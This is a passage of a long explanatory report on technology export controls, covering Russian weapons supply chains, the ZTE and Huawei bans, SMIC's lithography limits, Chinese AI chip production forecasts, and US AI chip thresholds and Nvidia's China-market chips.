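These are outsiders' estimates of secret production, but output clearly rose. Russia also spent far more money on weapons and put its factories on extra shifts, so output might have risen sooner or further without the embargo. Egorov and colleagues found that firms that had relied on the banned imports lost 14% of their revenue in 2022 and 2023, compared with similar firms. Firms in science and technology lost about 20%, and revenue also fell at firms that had ever sold to the military. Most likely the state gave missile plants priority for scarce parts, which left less favoured firms short.

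### Chips from refrigerators

In May 2022 the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told senators that Ukrainians had found Russian equipment full of chips taken from dishwashers and refrigerators. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the claim in September and added that Russia had run out of semiconductors.

There is little public evidence that Russia took chips from imported kitchen appliances to use in weapons. European exports of appliances to Armenia and Kazakhstan jumped in 2022, but Russian households also wanted refrigerators after Western brands left the shops. No widely cited teardown of a recovered weapon has traced a chip to a kitchen appliance. The KSE study offers a simpler explanation, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*. Almost all the foreign parts found on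 the battlefield came from companies based in the countries that imposed the embargo. These companies mostly made the parts in factories abroad, and the parts reached Russia through distributors in places such as China, Hong Kong and Turkey.

Appliances and missiles can easily contain the same kind of chip, because both need cheap controllers and power electronics. A repair shop may have salvaged some chips from appliances during the worst shortage in mid-2022. Salvage makes no sense as a regular source, because distributors sell such chips by the thousand, already tested, for a few dollars each.

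### Baikal and Elbrus

Russian companies designed two families of processors for ordinary computers. Baikal Electronics used designs licensed from the British company Arm, and MCST developed its own architecture for the Elbrus line. Neither company had a factory, so TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, using a 28-nanometre process for the Baikal-M and Elbrus-8C and a 16-nanometre process for newer models. TSMC stopped supplying Russia after the invasion, and Britain sanctioned both companies in May 2022.

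Russia's most advanced chipmaker in volume production, Mikron near Moscow, works at about 90 nanometres. Going by the node names, a 28-nanometre design would take up roughly ten times the area if Mikron made it, and would run more slowly. In April 2022 press reports described a government plan to reach 28 nanometres by 2030. TSMC started volume production at that node in 2011, so Russia will be 19 years behind even if it keeps to the plan. In 2024 Russian officials announced the country's first domestically built machine for printing circuits, which works at 350 nanometres, a size the industry's leaders reached in the mid-1990s.

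The setback did less harm than these dates suggest. The processors sold mainly to state bodies, and had trouble competing even in that market. In late 2021 a technology subsidiary of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, tested an Elbrus server and found it far behind one with Intel chips. Buyers who could no longer get a Baikal or Elbrus computer could import an Intel or AMD one through a third country. Guided weapons depend mostly on foreign components of the kind that distributors stock.

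### Delay, cost and why small goods leak

Russia obtained the first working substitutes for ordinary chips and electronics within two to six months of the end of February 2022. Many were the original products, so Russia regained equal performance at the same time. Russian customs records show imports returning to their prewar quantity in 2023, but trading partners' figures show that they still had not by late 2025. Missile makers returned to their prewar output between the end of 2022 and September 2023, a setback of about ten to eighteen months against a steady prewar rate. Russia has no equivalent of its own for processors like Baikal and Elbrus, and the official target implies a delay of at least eight years.

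The cost can only be estimated roughly. If Russia paid a 50% premium on the whole $12.5 billion in 2023, a third of that, about $4.2 billion, was markup. The premium was below 50% for most of the war, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than an average. It is small compared with a military budget of more than $100 billion that year. Civilian firms that could not get parts at all probably lost more.

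Small, cheap, mass-produced goods leak through embargoes more than anything else because the target needs so few of them. Suppose a country builds 2,000 missiles a year with 100 foreign chips in each. It needs 200,000 chips, less than one in five million of the more than a trillion sold worldwide each year. In the KSE figures, Russia took a nearly negligible share of the coalition's exports of the 50 kinds of goods even before the invasion, while China takes so much that nobody could detect onward sales to Russia in the totals.

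Such goods also have many sellers and innocent buyers. In the trademark study, 69% of the firms importing Western brands used at least one new combination of product, brand and exporting country after the sanctions, and many of those firms were new to the business. Inspecting each firm would cost far more than the chips are worth. The story about Iraq's PlayStation 2s, true or not, depended on the same weakness at customs. The AI chips that traders have smuggled into China cost tens of thousands of dollars each and come mostly from one designer, so they are easier to count, but smugglers can still hide them.

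Authorities can monitor payments more easily than parcels. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov found significantly less trade through intermediaries in sanctioned products whose sellers usually rely on bank finance. This fits how quickly India pulled back in 2024 after a warning to its banks. Cheap parts that a trader can pay for in advance avoid this check because the sale doesn't need bank finance.

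## Denying the machines that make chips: ZTE, Huawei and SMIC since 2018

Russia's weapons makers needed few parts, so they could replace a Western supplier with a trader in Hong Kong. ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telephone network equipment, needed American chips in large numbers, and an American ban stopped its operations within weeks in 2018. Its larger rival Huawei lost access to its main chip manufacturer in 2020 and did not sell another phone with a new processor of its own design for almost three years. A good Chinese chip factory would have protected both companies, but such a factory needs machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Since 2019 the governments of those countries have blocked the sale of more and more of these machines to China.

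### ZTE's three months

ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to shipping American goods illegally to Iran and North Korea. The settlement included a denial order, which bars a company from receiving anything subject to American export rules. BIS suspended the order on condition that ZTE kept to the terms. ZTE then falsely told officials that it had disciplined 35 employees involved in the shipments, and BIS activated the order on 15 April 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018).

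The ban was to last seven years. The Indian news site Firstpost noted that ZTE relied on American components for its phones and network equipment. In early May, ZTE announced that it had ceased its major operations. A manufacturer cannot quickly swap one chip for another, because engineers design the circuit board and write the software around a particular chip.

ZTE recovered because of a political decision, without ever finding a substitute for the American technology it had lost. President Trump took up its case in May 2018, and his trade adviser Peter Navarro later said that Trump had agreed to lift the ban as a goodwill gesture to China's president, Xi Jinping. BIS allowed some technical support from 2 July, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, and lifted the ban on 13 July, after ZTE had paid the last part of a $1.4 billion penalty. ZTE also replaced its whole board and senior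 management and accepted a new suspended order, which BIS could activate at any time in the following ten years. On the day the ban ended, the company forecast a heavy loss for the first half of the year, according to the trade publication RCR Wireless.

ZTE was without American parts for 89 days. The episode is good evidence of how much a Chinese electronics company depended on American suppliers in 2018, but not of how long replacing them would have taken.

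### How Huawei lost its chip factory

Huawei designs its own phone processors, called Kirin, and until 2020 TSMC made the best of them in Taiwan. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which meant American companies needed licences to supply it. Google could no longer provide its apps for new Huawei phones, which hurt sales outside China. TSMC kept making Huawei's chips, because too little of their value came from the United States for American rules to apply. Huawei was then the only customer for TSMC's first process that used extreme ultraviolet light and, with Apple, one of the first two for its 5-nanometre process, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a study by chip analysts who took apart a recent Huawei phone processor.

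On 15 May 2020 BIS closed this gap by extending the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories, including TSMC's, made to Huawei's designs with certain American equipment. BIS, as quoted by the law firm Paul Hastings, said it wanted to restrict Huawei's ability to use American technology "to design and manufacture its semiconductors abroad". Factories could still deliver chips already in production if they shipped them before 14 September, according to Orrick's *Commerce Department Expands Export Controls Regarding Huawei* (2020). The May rule left Huawei free to buy standard chips designed by other companies, but BIS restricted those too in August.

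Huawei had prepared for this. It reported inventories of about 167 billion yuan ($24 billion) at the end of 2019, 73% more than a year earlier, though the figure includes finished goods as well as chips. In September 2020 Guo Ping, then one of its chairmen, said the company had enough chips for base stations and other business customers but was still looking for a solution for phones. Phone production uses up a stockpile far faster because it needs hundreds of millions of chips a year.

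Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019 and, by market researchers' estimates, about 35 million in 2021. Roughly a third of the drop came from Huawei's sale of its cheaper brand, Honor, in November 2020. Honor had shipped about 70 million phones a year, and its phones continued to sell under the new owner. Huawei sold Honor because of the embargo, so this part of the drop was an indirect effect. Revenue from Huawei's consumer business halved in 2021.

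### The phone of August 2023

In October 2020, Huawei began putting the last of its TSMC processors, the 5-nanometre Kirin 9000, into phones. The US government then let the American company Qualcomm sell Huawei processors limited to 4G networks, when rival phones already had 5G. These were Huawei's first replacement for the TSMC processors, and it launched a top-range phone with them in July 2021, about four months later than usual.

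Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro at the end of August 2023. It advertised the phone's satellite calling but gave no details of the processor, according to TechCentral, a South African news site. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, opened one within days. Its *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* identified the chip as a new Kirin made by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on a 7-nanometre process. This was less surprising than the headlines suggested, since TechInsights had already found a simpler 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022.

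Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, said the Mate 60 Pro showed that the controls were working because its chip was "years behind" American ones, according to *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process* (Manners, 2024). She was right about the gap, but a company can still rebuild its business with chips that are years behind. Huawei says it has since shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips, according to *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

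| What Huawei lost | When it would have had it | When it had it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new top-range phone | March 2021 | July 2021, with a 4G Qualcomm chip | 4 months |
| A new processor of its own | Autumn 2021 | August 2023 | About 2 years |
| A process as dense as TSMC's 5 nanometres | October 2020, already in use | Not by late 2026, for a single layer of transistors | More than 6 years |
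| 240 million phones a year | 2019, already achieved | Not by late 2026 | More than 6 years |

The expected dates in the upper half of the table assume that Huawei would have kept to its yearly launch schedule. Counting from the last TSMC deliveries in September 2020 would make the wait for a new Kirin almost three years, but this would overstate the delay by about a year, because Huawei had just launched a processor and would not have replaced it until the following year. The last line of the table is the least certain, because the sale of Honor and the loss of Google's apps would have kept sales down even if Huawei had got its chips back.

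### Printing lines finer than the light allows

A chip factory prints each layer of a circuit by shining light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a wafer coated with photoresist. This step is lithography. The finest pattern that one exposure can print depends on the wavelength of the light, λ, and on the numerical aperture of the lens, NA, which measures how wide a cone of light it can gather:

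smallest pitch = 2 × k × λ ÷ NA

The smallest pitch a machine can print, measured from the start of one line to the start of the next, is 2 × *k* × wavelength ÷ aperture, where *k* is a factor that engineers have pushed down to about 0.28. The best older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres with a film of water under the lens, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Their smallest pitch is therefore 2 × 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 80 nanometres. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine uses light of 13.5 nanometres and mirrors with an aperture of 0.33, which gives a pitch of about 23 nanometres. In practice factories need more margin, but EUV still prints in one exposure what would take a DUV machine two or more.

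The finest wires in SMIC's latest chips have a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, far below what DUV light can print in one exposure. Factories can get around this limit by printing half of the lines, shifting the pattern by half a step and printing the other half between them, but the second exposure must land within a few nanometres of its target. They can also print widely spaced lines, coat the sides of each with a thin film, and remove the original lines so that only the film remains. Each line leaves two thinner ones, which halves the pitch, and doing this twice divides it by four. Ahmad and Wagner deduce from the spacing of the transistors that SMIC starts with lines 128 nanometres apart and ends with a 32-nanometre grid.

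These methods work, and TSMC used them for its original 7-nanometre process. But they add masks, coatings and etching steps, so each wafer takes longer to make and uses more machine time, and each added step can go wrong.

### What a low yield costs

The yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If faults fall at random, with an average of *D* on each square centimetre, a chip with an area of *A* square centimetres escapes all of them with a probability of

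yield = e^(−A × D)

The yield, or share of chips that work, falls exponentially as chip area grows, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a fault. Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 to process at both a well-practised factory, which leaves 0.1 faults per square centimetre, and a less practised one, which leaves 0.3. The prices and fault rates are invented, but the chip sizes are those of the Kirin 9030, Huawei's phone processor of late 2025, and of the dies (pieces of silicon) in Huawei's 2026 and 2025 AI chips.

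| Area of one die | Dies on a wafer | Good dies, 0.1 faults | Cost each | Good dies, 0.3 faults | Cost each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 mm² (phone) | 448 | 390 | $26 | 294 | $34 |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 143 | 96 | $104 | 43 | $233 |
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 80 | 41 | $244 | 11 | $909 |

Tripling the fault rate adds about 30% to the cost of the phone processor, but multiplies the cost of the largest die by 3.7. The actual increase for large dies is smaller, because designers include spare circuits and sell partly faulty chips as slower models. A factory with a high fault rate can still make phone processors much more easily than AI chips, so the Mate 60 Pro was weak evidence that SMIC could make AI chips in quantity.

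Low yield costs a factory money, and it also reduces output if the factory cannot buy more machines to process extra wafers.

### The machines that China cannot buy

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines. SMIC ordered one in 2018 for about $120 million, for delivery in early 2019. The Dutch government, under pressure from Washington, let ASML's export licence lapse that year, and no EUV machine has ever gone to mainland China.

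BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020. It set a presumption of denial only for equipment uniquely required for chips of 10 nanometres or less, which left out most of what SMIC wanted. The same DUV machine can make a 28-nanometre chip for a car and, with repeated patterning, a 7-nanometre one for a phone.

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence for American equipment going to any Chinese plant that made logic chips at about 16 nanometres or below, or memory above certain densities. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to help such plants, so engineers from American toolmakers who had been servicing machines in China left within days. The same rules restricted AI chips. In 2023 Japan also put export controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines.

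The allies announced these measures months before they took effect, and Chinese chipmakers bought what they could. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 40% in 2024. A lithography machine can work for decades if maintained, so these purchases still support Chinese production.

The rules of December 2024 covered 24 more types of equipment and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. They also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), on which the leading AI chips depend. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States made it in quantity. BIS required a licence for HBM that could deliver more than two gigabytes a second per square millimetre, a limit low enough to cover every type then in production. It used the foreign direct product rule to apply this requirement to the two Korean makers.

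The United States has been less consistent in restricting chip-design software. It restricted software for designing the most advanced chips in 2022 and a much wider range in 2025, then dropped the wider restriction in less than two months as part of a trade deal involving Chinese rare earths. Huawei did not benefit because it was still on the Entity List.

### SMIC's best process in late 2026

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production is N+3, its third version of 7 nanometres. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found it in the Kirin 9030 processor of Huawei's Mate 80 phones in December 2025, and judged it clearly less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process. They estimate that SMIC needs another generation,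 N+4, to match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, about 138 million.

Matching the density does not bring equal performance. The main core of the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's current low-power core draws 1 watt and is 20% faster at whole-number arithmetic. Apple's core does more than five times as much work for the same electricity, though some of that difference comes from Apple's better designs rather than the factory. The Kirin's graphics performance is about level with that of leading Android phones from three or four years earlier.

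Huawei claims that its newest phone chip, the Kirin 9050 of September 2026, fits 53.5% more transistors into the same footprint. The chip uses a technique the company calls LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two layers of silicon and bonds them face to face. Ahmad and Wagner warn that such figures can't be compared with those of an ordinary process, because stacking two layers raises the count even if the factory prints no finer than before. Counted the same way, AMD's stacked chips would be far denser than anything on Huawei's roadmap.

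Dates of mass production give a rough measure of what the lost machines have cost SMIC.

| Process | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or 14 nanometres, before the embargo | 2015 | Late 2019 | About 4 years |
| 7 nanometres, second SMIC version | 2018 | 2023 | About 5 years |
| Density of TSMC's N6 | Late 2020 | Late 2025 | About 5 years |
| Density of TSMC's 5 nanometres | 2020 | 2028 at the latest, if the roadmap holds | Up to 8 years |

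SMIC was already about four years behind TSMC before anyone refused it a machine, so the embargo accounts for perhaps one year of the five-year lag in the middle of the table. The effect grows at the next node, because each further shrink with DUV light needs more manufacturing steps than the last. The 2028 date comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. It expects Huawei to use N+4 in an AI chip due at the end of that year, and thinks SMIC will be unable to go beyond the equivalent of 5 nanometres this decade.

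Estimates of SMIC's capacity for advanced chips differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, put its capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware reported a goal of 100,000 wafers a month for the same class of chips after a fivefold increase over two years, which implies a starting point of 20,000. It also gave a figure of 30,000 to 50,000 for all chips at 22 nanometres and below. The 45,000 and 20,000 figures cannot both be right for 2025, and SMIC does not publish its own.

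Demand is not what limits SMIC's output. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with nearly 91% from Chinese customers, and its co-chief executive Zhao Haijun expects the industry to be severely short of capacity from 2027 to mid-2028 (Global Times, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*). SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong. Ahmad and Wagner say that the government ordered this, and that restrictions on SMIC alone will matter less as the knowledge spreads to other factories.

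### Huawei's AI chips and the shortage of memory

Huawei sells AI chips under the name Ascend. Counts of its output differ because they measure different things.

| Source | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | All finished Ascend chips | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Bloomberg | The 910C model only | About 300,000 | 600,000 planned |
| Bloomberg | Dies for all models | – | Up to 1.6 million planned |
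| IDC, a market research firm | Chips shipped in China | – | 572,000 in the first half |

The Bloomberg report, which The Japan Times carried, relied on people familiar with Huawei's plans. According to Gulf News' version, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, the plan included dies Huawei already had in stock and guesses about yield. Each of the main models contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make about 800,000 chips, roughly half of Epoch's figure. IDC's count for six months already comes to 70% of that. Bloomberg's sources were describing a plan from 2025, so Epoch's later estimate, which matches one in the Wall Street Journal, is probably more accurate.

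Until 2026 Huawei depended heavily on chips made before the rules tightened, or in spite of them. A teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The Ascend 950, which replaced it in 2026, uses SMIC's N+3 process. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that N+3 was unsuitable for large AI chips because the yield would be too low. Epoch reports that Huawei was already mass-producing the first version of the 950 by then. Huawei had shrunk each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably to improve the yield. In the invented example above, that change cuts the cost of a die by three quarters.

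The smaller dies also make a weaker chip. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that favours the controls, noted that Huawei's new chip for 2026 would be less powerful than its best chip of 2025. By its specifications, the 950 does about half the low-precision arithmetic of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, and about a seventh of that of Nvidia's current B300. Both Epoch and the Council expect Nvidia's lead to be about 17 times in 2027. Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips together, as Chinese and Indian engineers did with ordinary processors in the 1990s. Its largest system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack.

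Epoch compares total output by converting chips into H100 equivalents. Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range is 6%. The comparison probably overstates Huawei's position, because its software is less mature.

Memory now limits this output more than SMIC does, by Epoch's account. Its breakdown of the 1.5 million chips shows how Huawei gets round the restriction of December 2024:

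- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT, with half the bandwidth of the memory in the 910C. Huawei sells them for the part of running an AI model that depends least on memory speed.
- 510,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the rule or smugglers have brought in since.
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.

A third of the output therefore depends on foreign memory, most of it from a stock that Epoch expects to run out this year. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best. Epoch estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's computing power until 2028. Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, and Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in the supply of usable HBM to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. After that, the weakness of each Huawei chip would matter more than the memory shortage.

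CXMT has done better with ordinary memory. Ahmad and Wagner found its chips alongside Samsung's in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. According to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), CXMT announced mass production of a new generation in September 2026, and Huawei brought its next AI chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027. But a company that can make good flat memory chips still has to learn to stack them and wire them together through thousands of tiny connections, which is most of the difficulty of making HBM.

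### Chinese lithography machines

China's toolmakers have made much more progress with machines that etch and coat wafers than with lithography. In July 2026 a Shanghai company delivered its first five immersion DUV machines, which use water under the lens (DIGITIMES, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation*, 2026). Factories are still testing them for 28-nanometre production. China aims to make five such machines a year, while ASML makes about 130 (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026). At that rate, the Chinese machines cannot replace imported ones for a long time, even if they work perfectly.

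An EUV machine is much harder to build. ASML's machine fires a powerful laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, turning the tin into a plasma that emits EUV light. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the machine directs it with extremely precise mirrors inside a vacuum. ASML spent more than 20 years working on the light source with an American and a German partner.

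Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had finished an EUV prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen early that year. The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* (October 2026) repeats the report and adds that the machine produces EUV light but has not yet made a working chip. The same month, Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026).

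Also in October, the startup Langdao Silex showed a separate light source at a Shanghai trade fair but did not switch it on. It claims more than 15 watts and 100 hours of continuous running. Commercial machines need about 500 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that the company seems to measure power at the plasma, before the mirrors lose much of the light, whereas ASML measures the light the mirrors collect. Measured ASML's way, its early machines had 11 watts in 2012, and its sources reached 250 watts in 2018 and 2019. A company that repeated this progress from 2026 would have a production source in about 2032 or 2033.

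| Who | Expected date of Chinese chips made with EUV |
|---|---|
| The Chinese government's target, according to Reuters | 2028 |
| People close to the Shenzhen project, according to Reuters | 2030 |
| Epoch AI | After 2030 |
| Experts quoted by the Korea Herald | Doubtful before the late 2030s |

The experts cited in the Korea Herald are South Korean professors, and South Korea competes with China in chips. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China announces prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the restrictions are pointless. The counterargument is that Chinese engineers know that EUV works and how ASML solved its main problems, which should save them years. India took two decades to develop its rocket engine even with Russian help, but China has far more money and people working on EUV.

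If the first Chinese EUV machine makes chips in 2030, that will be about eleven years after SMIC expected to receive one from ASML. It would be only a first working substitute, and equal quantity would take years longer. A fair guess is that the refusal caused a delay closer to eight years, because SMIC was only starting on 14 nanometres in 2019 and would probably not have used EUV in mass production straight away.

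### Where the forecast for 2028 comes from

In a report published on 24 November 2026, UBS Securities expects Chinese companies' share of China's AI chip market to rise from about 41% in 2025 to 83% in 2027 and 88% in 2028, and their shipments to pass ten million chips a year by 2030. The Chinese news site Guancha summarised the report, and other outlets repeated the summary, including HK01 in *瑞銀看高本土算力生態 料2028年國產AI晶片市佔88% 出貨增六倍*. Other analysts have reached a similar figure, 90%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

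These are shares of the chips that people in China buy, which is different from the share of the demand that Chinese makers can meet. When imports fall, the domestic share rises even if domestic factories make nothing more. IDC counted about 4 million AI chips shipped in China in 2025, of which 1.65 million were Chinese. If Chinese makers shipped the same 1.65 million in 2028 and imports fell to 225,000, their share would be

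1.65 ÷ (1.65 + 0.225) = 88%

China would then have met the forecast with fewer than half as many chips as in 2025. UBS forecasts fast growth in Chinese output, so it does not expect this, but both outcomes could produce the same share.

China received about 2 million AI chips in the first half of 2026, and 64% of them were Chinese, according to IDC figures reported in World Journal's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%*. At that pace, China would receive about 2.6 million Chinese chips over the full year, 55% more than in 2025, and 1.4 million imported ones, 39% fewer. The total would remain at 4 million. So far Chinese chips have replaced American ones, whose sale in China both governments have discouraged, without increasing the number of chips China gets.

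Chip counts also don't account for differences in speed. UBS itself says China still needs breakthroughs in high-end chips for training AI models and in the software that supports them.

A draft Chinese government plan for a $295 billion national network of AI data centres calls for 80% domestic chips, with a timeline that runs to 2028. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, doubts that Chinese factories can supply enough. The government could meet the target by refusing foreign chips, but it would then have to build fewer data centres if domestic supply fell short.

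*China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reports a slower forecast, based on what the factories can produce, that puts China's self-sufficiency in chips from advanced processes at 66% in 2035. This doesn't contradict UBS, because it covers phone and computer processors as well as AI chips. Chinese AI-chip designers may get most of the domestic market by 2028 and still have to compete with China's phone makers for scarce wafers.

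## Stockpiles, weaker versions, smuggling and rented computers: AI chips for China since 2022

Huawei produces far less AI computing power than Nvidia, so Chinese AI companies still depend heavily on American-designed chips. The United States has restricted sales of those chips to China since October 2022. Chinese buyers stocked up before each new rule, bought versions that Nvidia had weakened to comply, obtained smuggled chips, and rented computers in other countries. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six months, although American companies have many times more computing power.

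### The limits of October 2022

BIS published the rule on 7 October 2022, after telling Nvidia by letter in late August that it needed licences for its best chips. BIS said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim in a speech three weeks earlier, saying that the United States used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A few thousand good chips reaching a weapons laboratory would defeat BIS's narrower aim, but Sullivan's could still be met if China got a million, provided it would otherwise have got several million.

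A chip needed a licence for export to China if its connection to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes per second or more and it also scored 4,800 or more on a measure of computing power. The score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. The A100, then Nvidia's most widely used AI chip, met both conditions, with a connection speed of 600 gigabytes per second and a score of 4,992. BIS included connection speed because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

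The rule also required a licence for many weaker chips if they were going into a Chinese supercomputer with a peak of 100 petaflops or more, a threshold TaihuLight had passed in 2016.

### The formula of October 2023

A year later BIS dropped the limit on connections and based the rule on a figure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can do each second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The TPP formula includes a factor of 2 because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. Like the MTOPS rating of the 1990s, TPP is a theoretical figure.

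BIS also set limits on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without them, a manufacturer could have sold several small chips, each below the TPP limit, for the buyer to combine.

| | H100 (banned) | H20 (permitted until April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| MacTOPS on 16-bit numbers | 494.75 | 74 |
| TPP | 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832 | 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368 |
| Area | 814 mm² | 814 mm² |
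| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |

The strictest rules apply to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Below those thresholds, BIS created a middle band in which the seller had to notify the government first, as exporters of fast computers had to in 1998. The band covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 fell outside it because its TPP was 1.3% below 2,400 and its density was below 3.2. Gaming cards and other chips not designed or marketed for data centres need a licence only if their TPP is at least 4,800.

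The 2023 revision extended the licence requirement to companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. That clause was later the subject of a dispute about rented computers.

### Buying before the door closed

Chinese companies could buy the A100 freely for about two years before the 2022 rule. High-Flyer, the investment fund behind the AI company DeepSeek, reportedly bought about 10,000 of them. That many A100s have the same combined TPP as about 3,150 H100s.

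The 2023 revision prompted a larger rush to buy chips. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about a fifth of it for delivery that year. The revision took effect before many of the later deliveries could be made, but Tencent told investors in November that it had enough chips to develop its main model for at least a couple more generations.

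A company with a stockpile of chips faces no delay at first, but it falls behind as newer chips come out. The A100 had the highest total processing performance (TPP) of any chip Nvidia sold in 2021, but less than a third of the TPP of Nvidia's best chip in 2023. Companies that stockpile chips also have to guess what the US government will restrict next.

### Versions made for the Chinese market

In November 2022, a month after the first rule, Nvidia was selling the A800, an A100 with its connection to other chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in March 2023, with the same slower connection but the full arithmetic speed of the H100. For much of 2023, a Chinese company could therefore legally buy a chip with three times the TPP of the A100, which BIS had set out to deny it.

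| Chip | Chinese buyers could get it from | TPP | Connection, gigabytes per second | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed from autumn 2022 |
| A800 | November 2022 | 4,992 | 400 | Licence needed from October 2023 |
| H800 | March 2023 | 15,832 | 400 | Licence needed from October 2023 |
| RTX 4090D | December 2023 | about 4,700 | none | Below the limit for gaming cards |
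| H20 | Early 2024 | 2,368 | 900 | Licence needed from April 2025 |

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. It reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication over the H800's slow connections. On that evidence, a skilled team lost about 15% of each chip's processing units to this weakness, plus the engineers' time.

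The H20 was a much weaker chip for training. Analysts estimated that Nvidia sold about a million in 2024, with a combined TPP equal to only about 150,000 H100s. But its memory supplied 4 terabytes a second, against 3.35 for the H100. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip must reread the model from memory for each word or part of a word, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 could therefore run many finished models at least as fast as the H100. The formula did not count memory speed, although slow memory had already held back TaihuLight.

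The RTX 4090D was a version of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card made for China. The ordinary 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia switched off 11% of its processing cores to bring it just under the limit of 4,800. Gaming cards are useful for small AI projects but poor for training large models, because they have little memory and no fast connection to one another.

Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong and gaming products, rose from $5.8 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $17.1 billion two years later. China's share of the company's revenue fell from about 21% to 13% over the same period because sales elsewhere grew much faster.

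### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, which halted sales. Three months later it allowed sales to resume (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August Nvidia agreed to give the American government 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators had summoned the company over supposed security flaws in the H20 and were discouraging Chinese firms from buying it.

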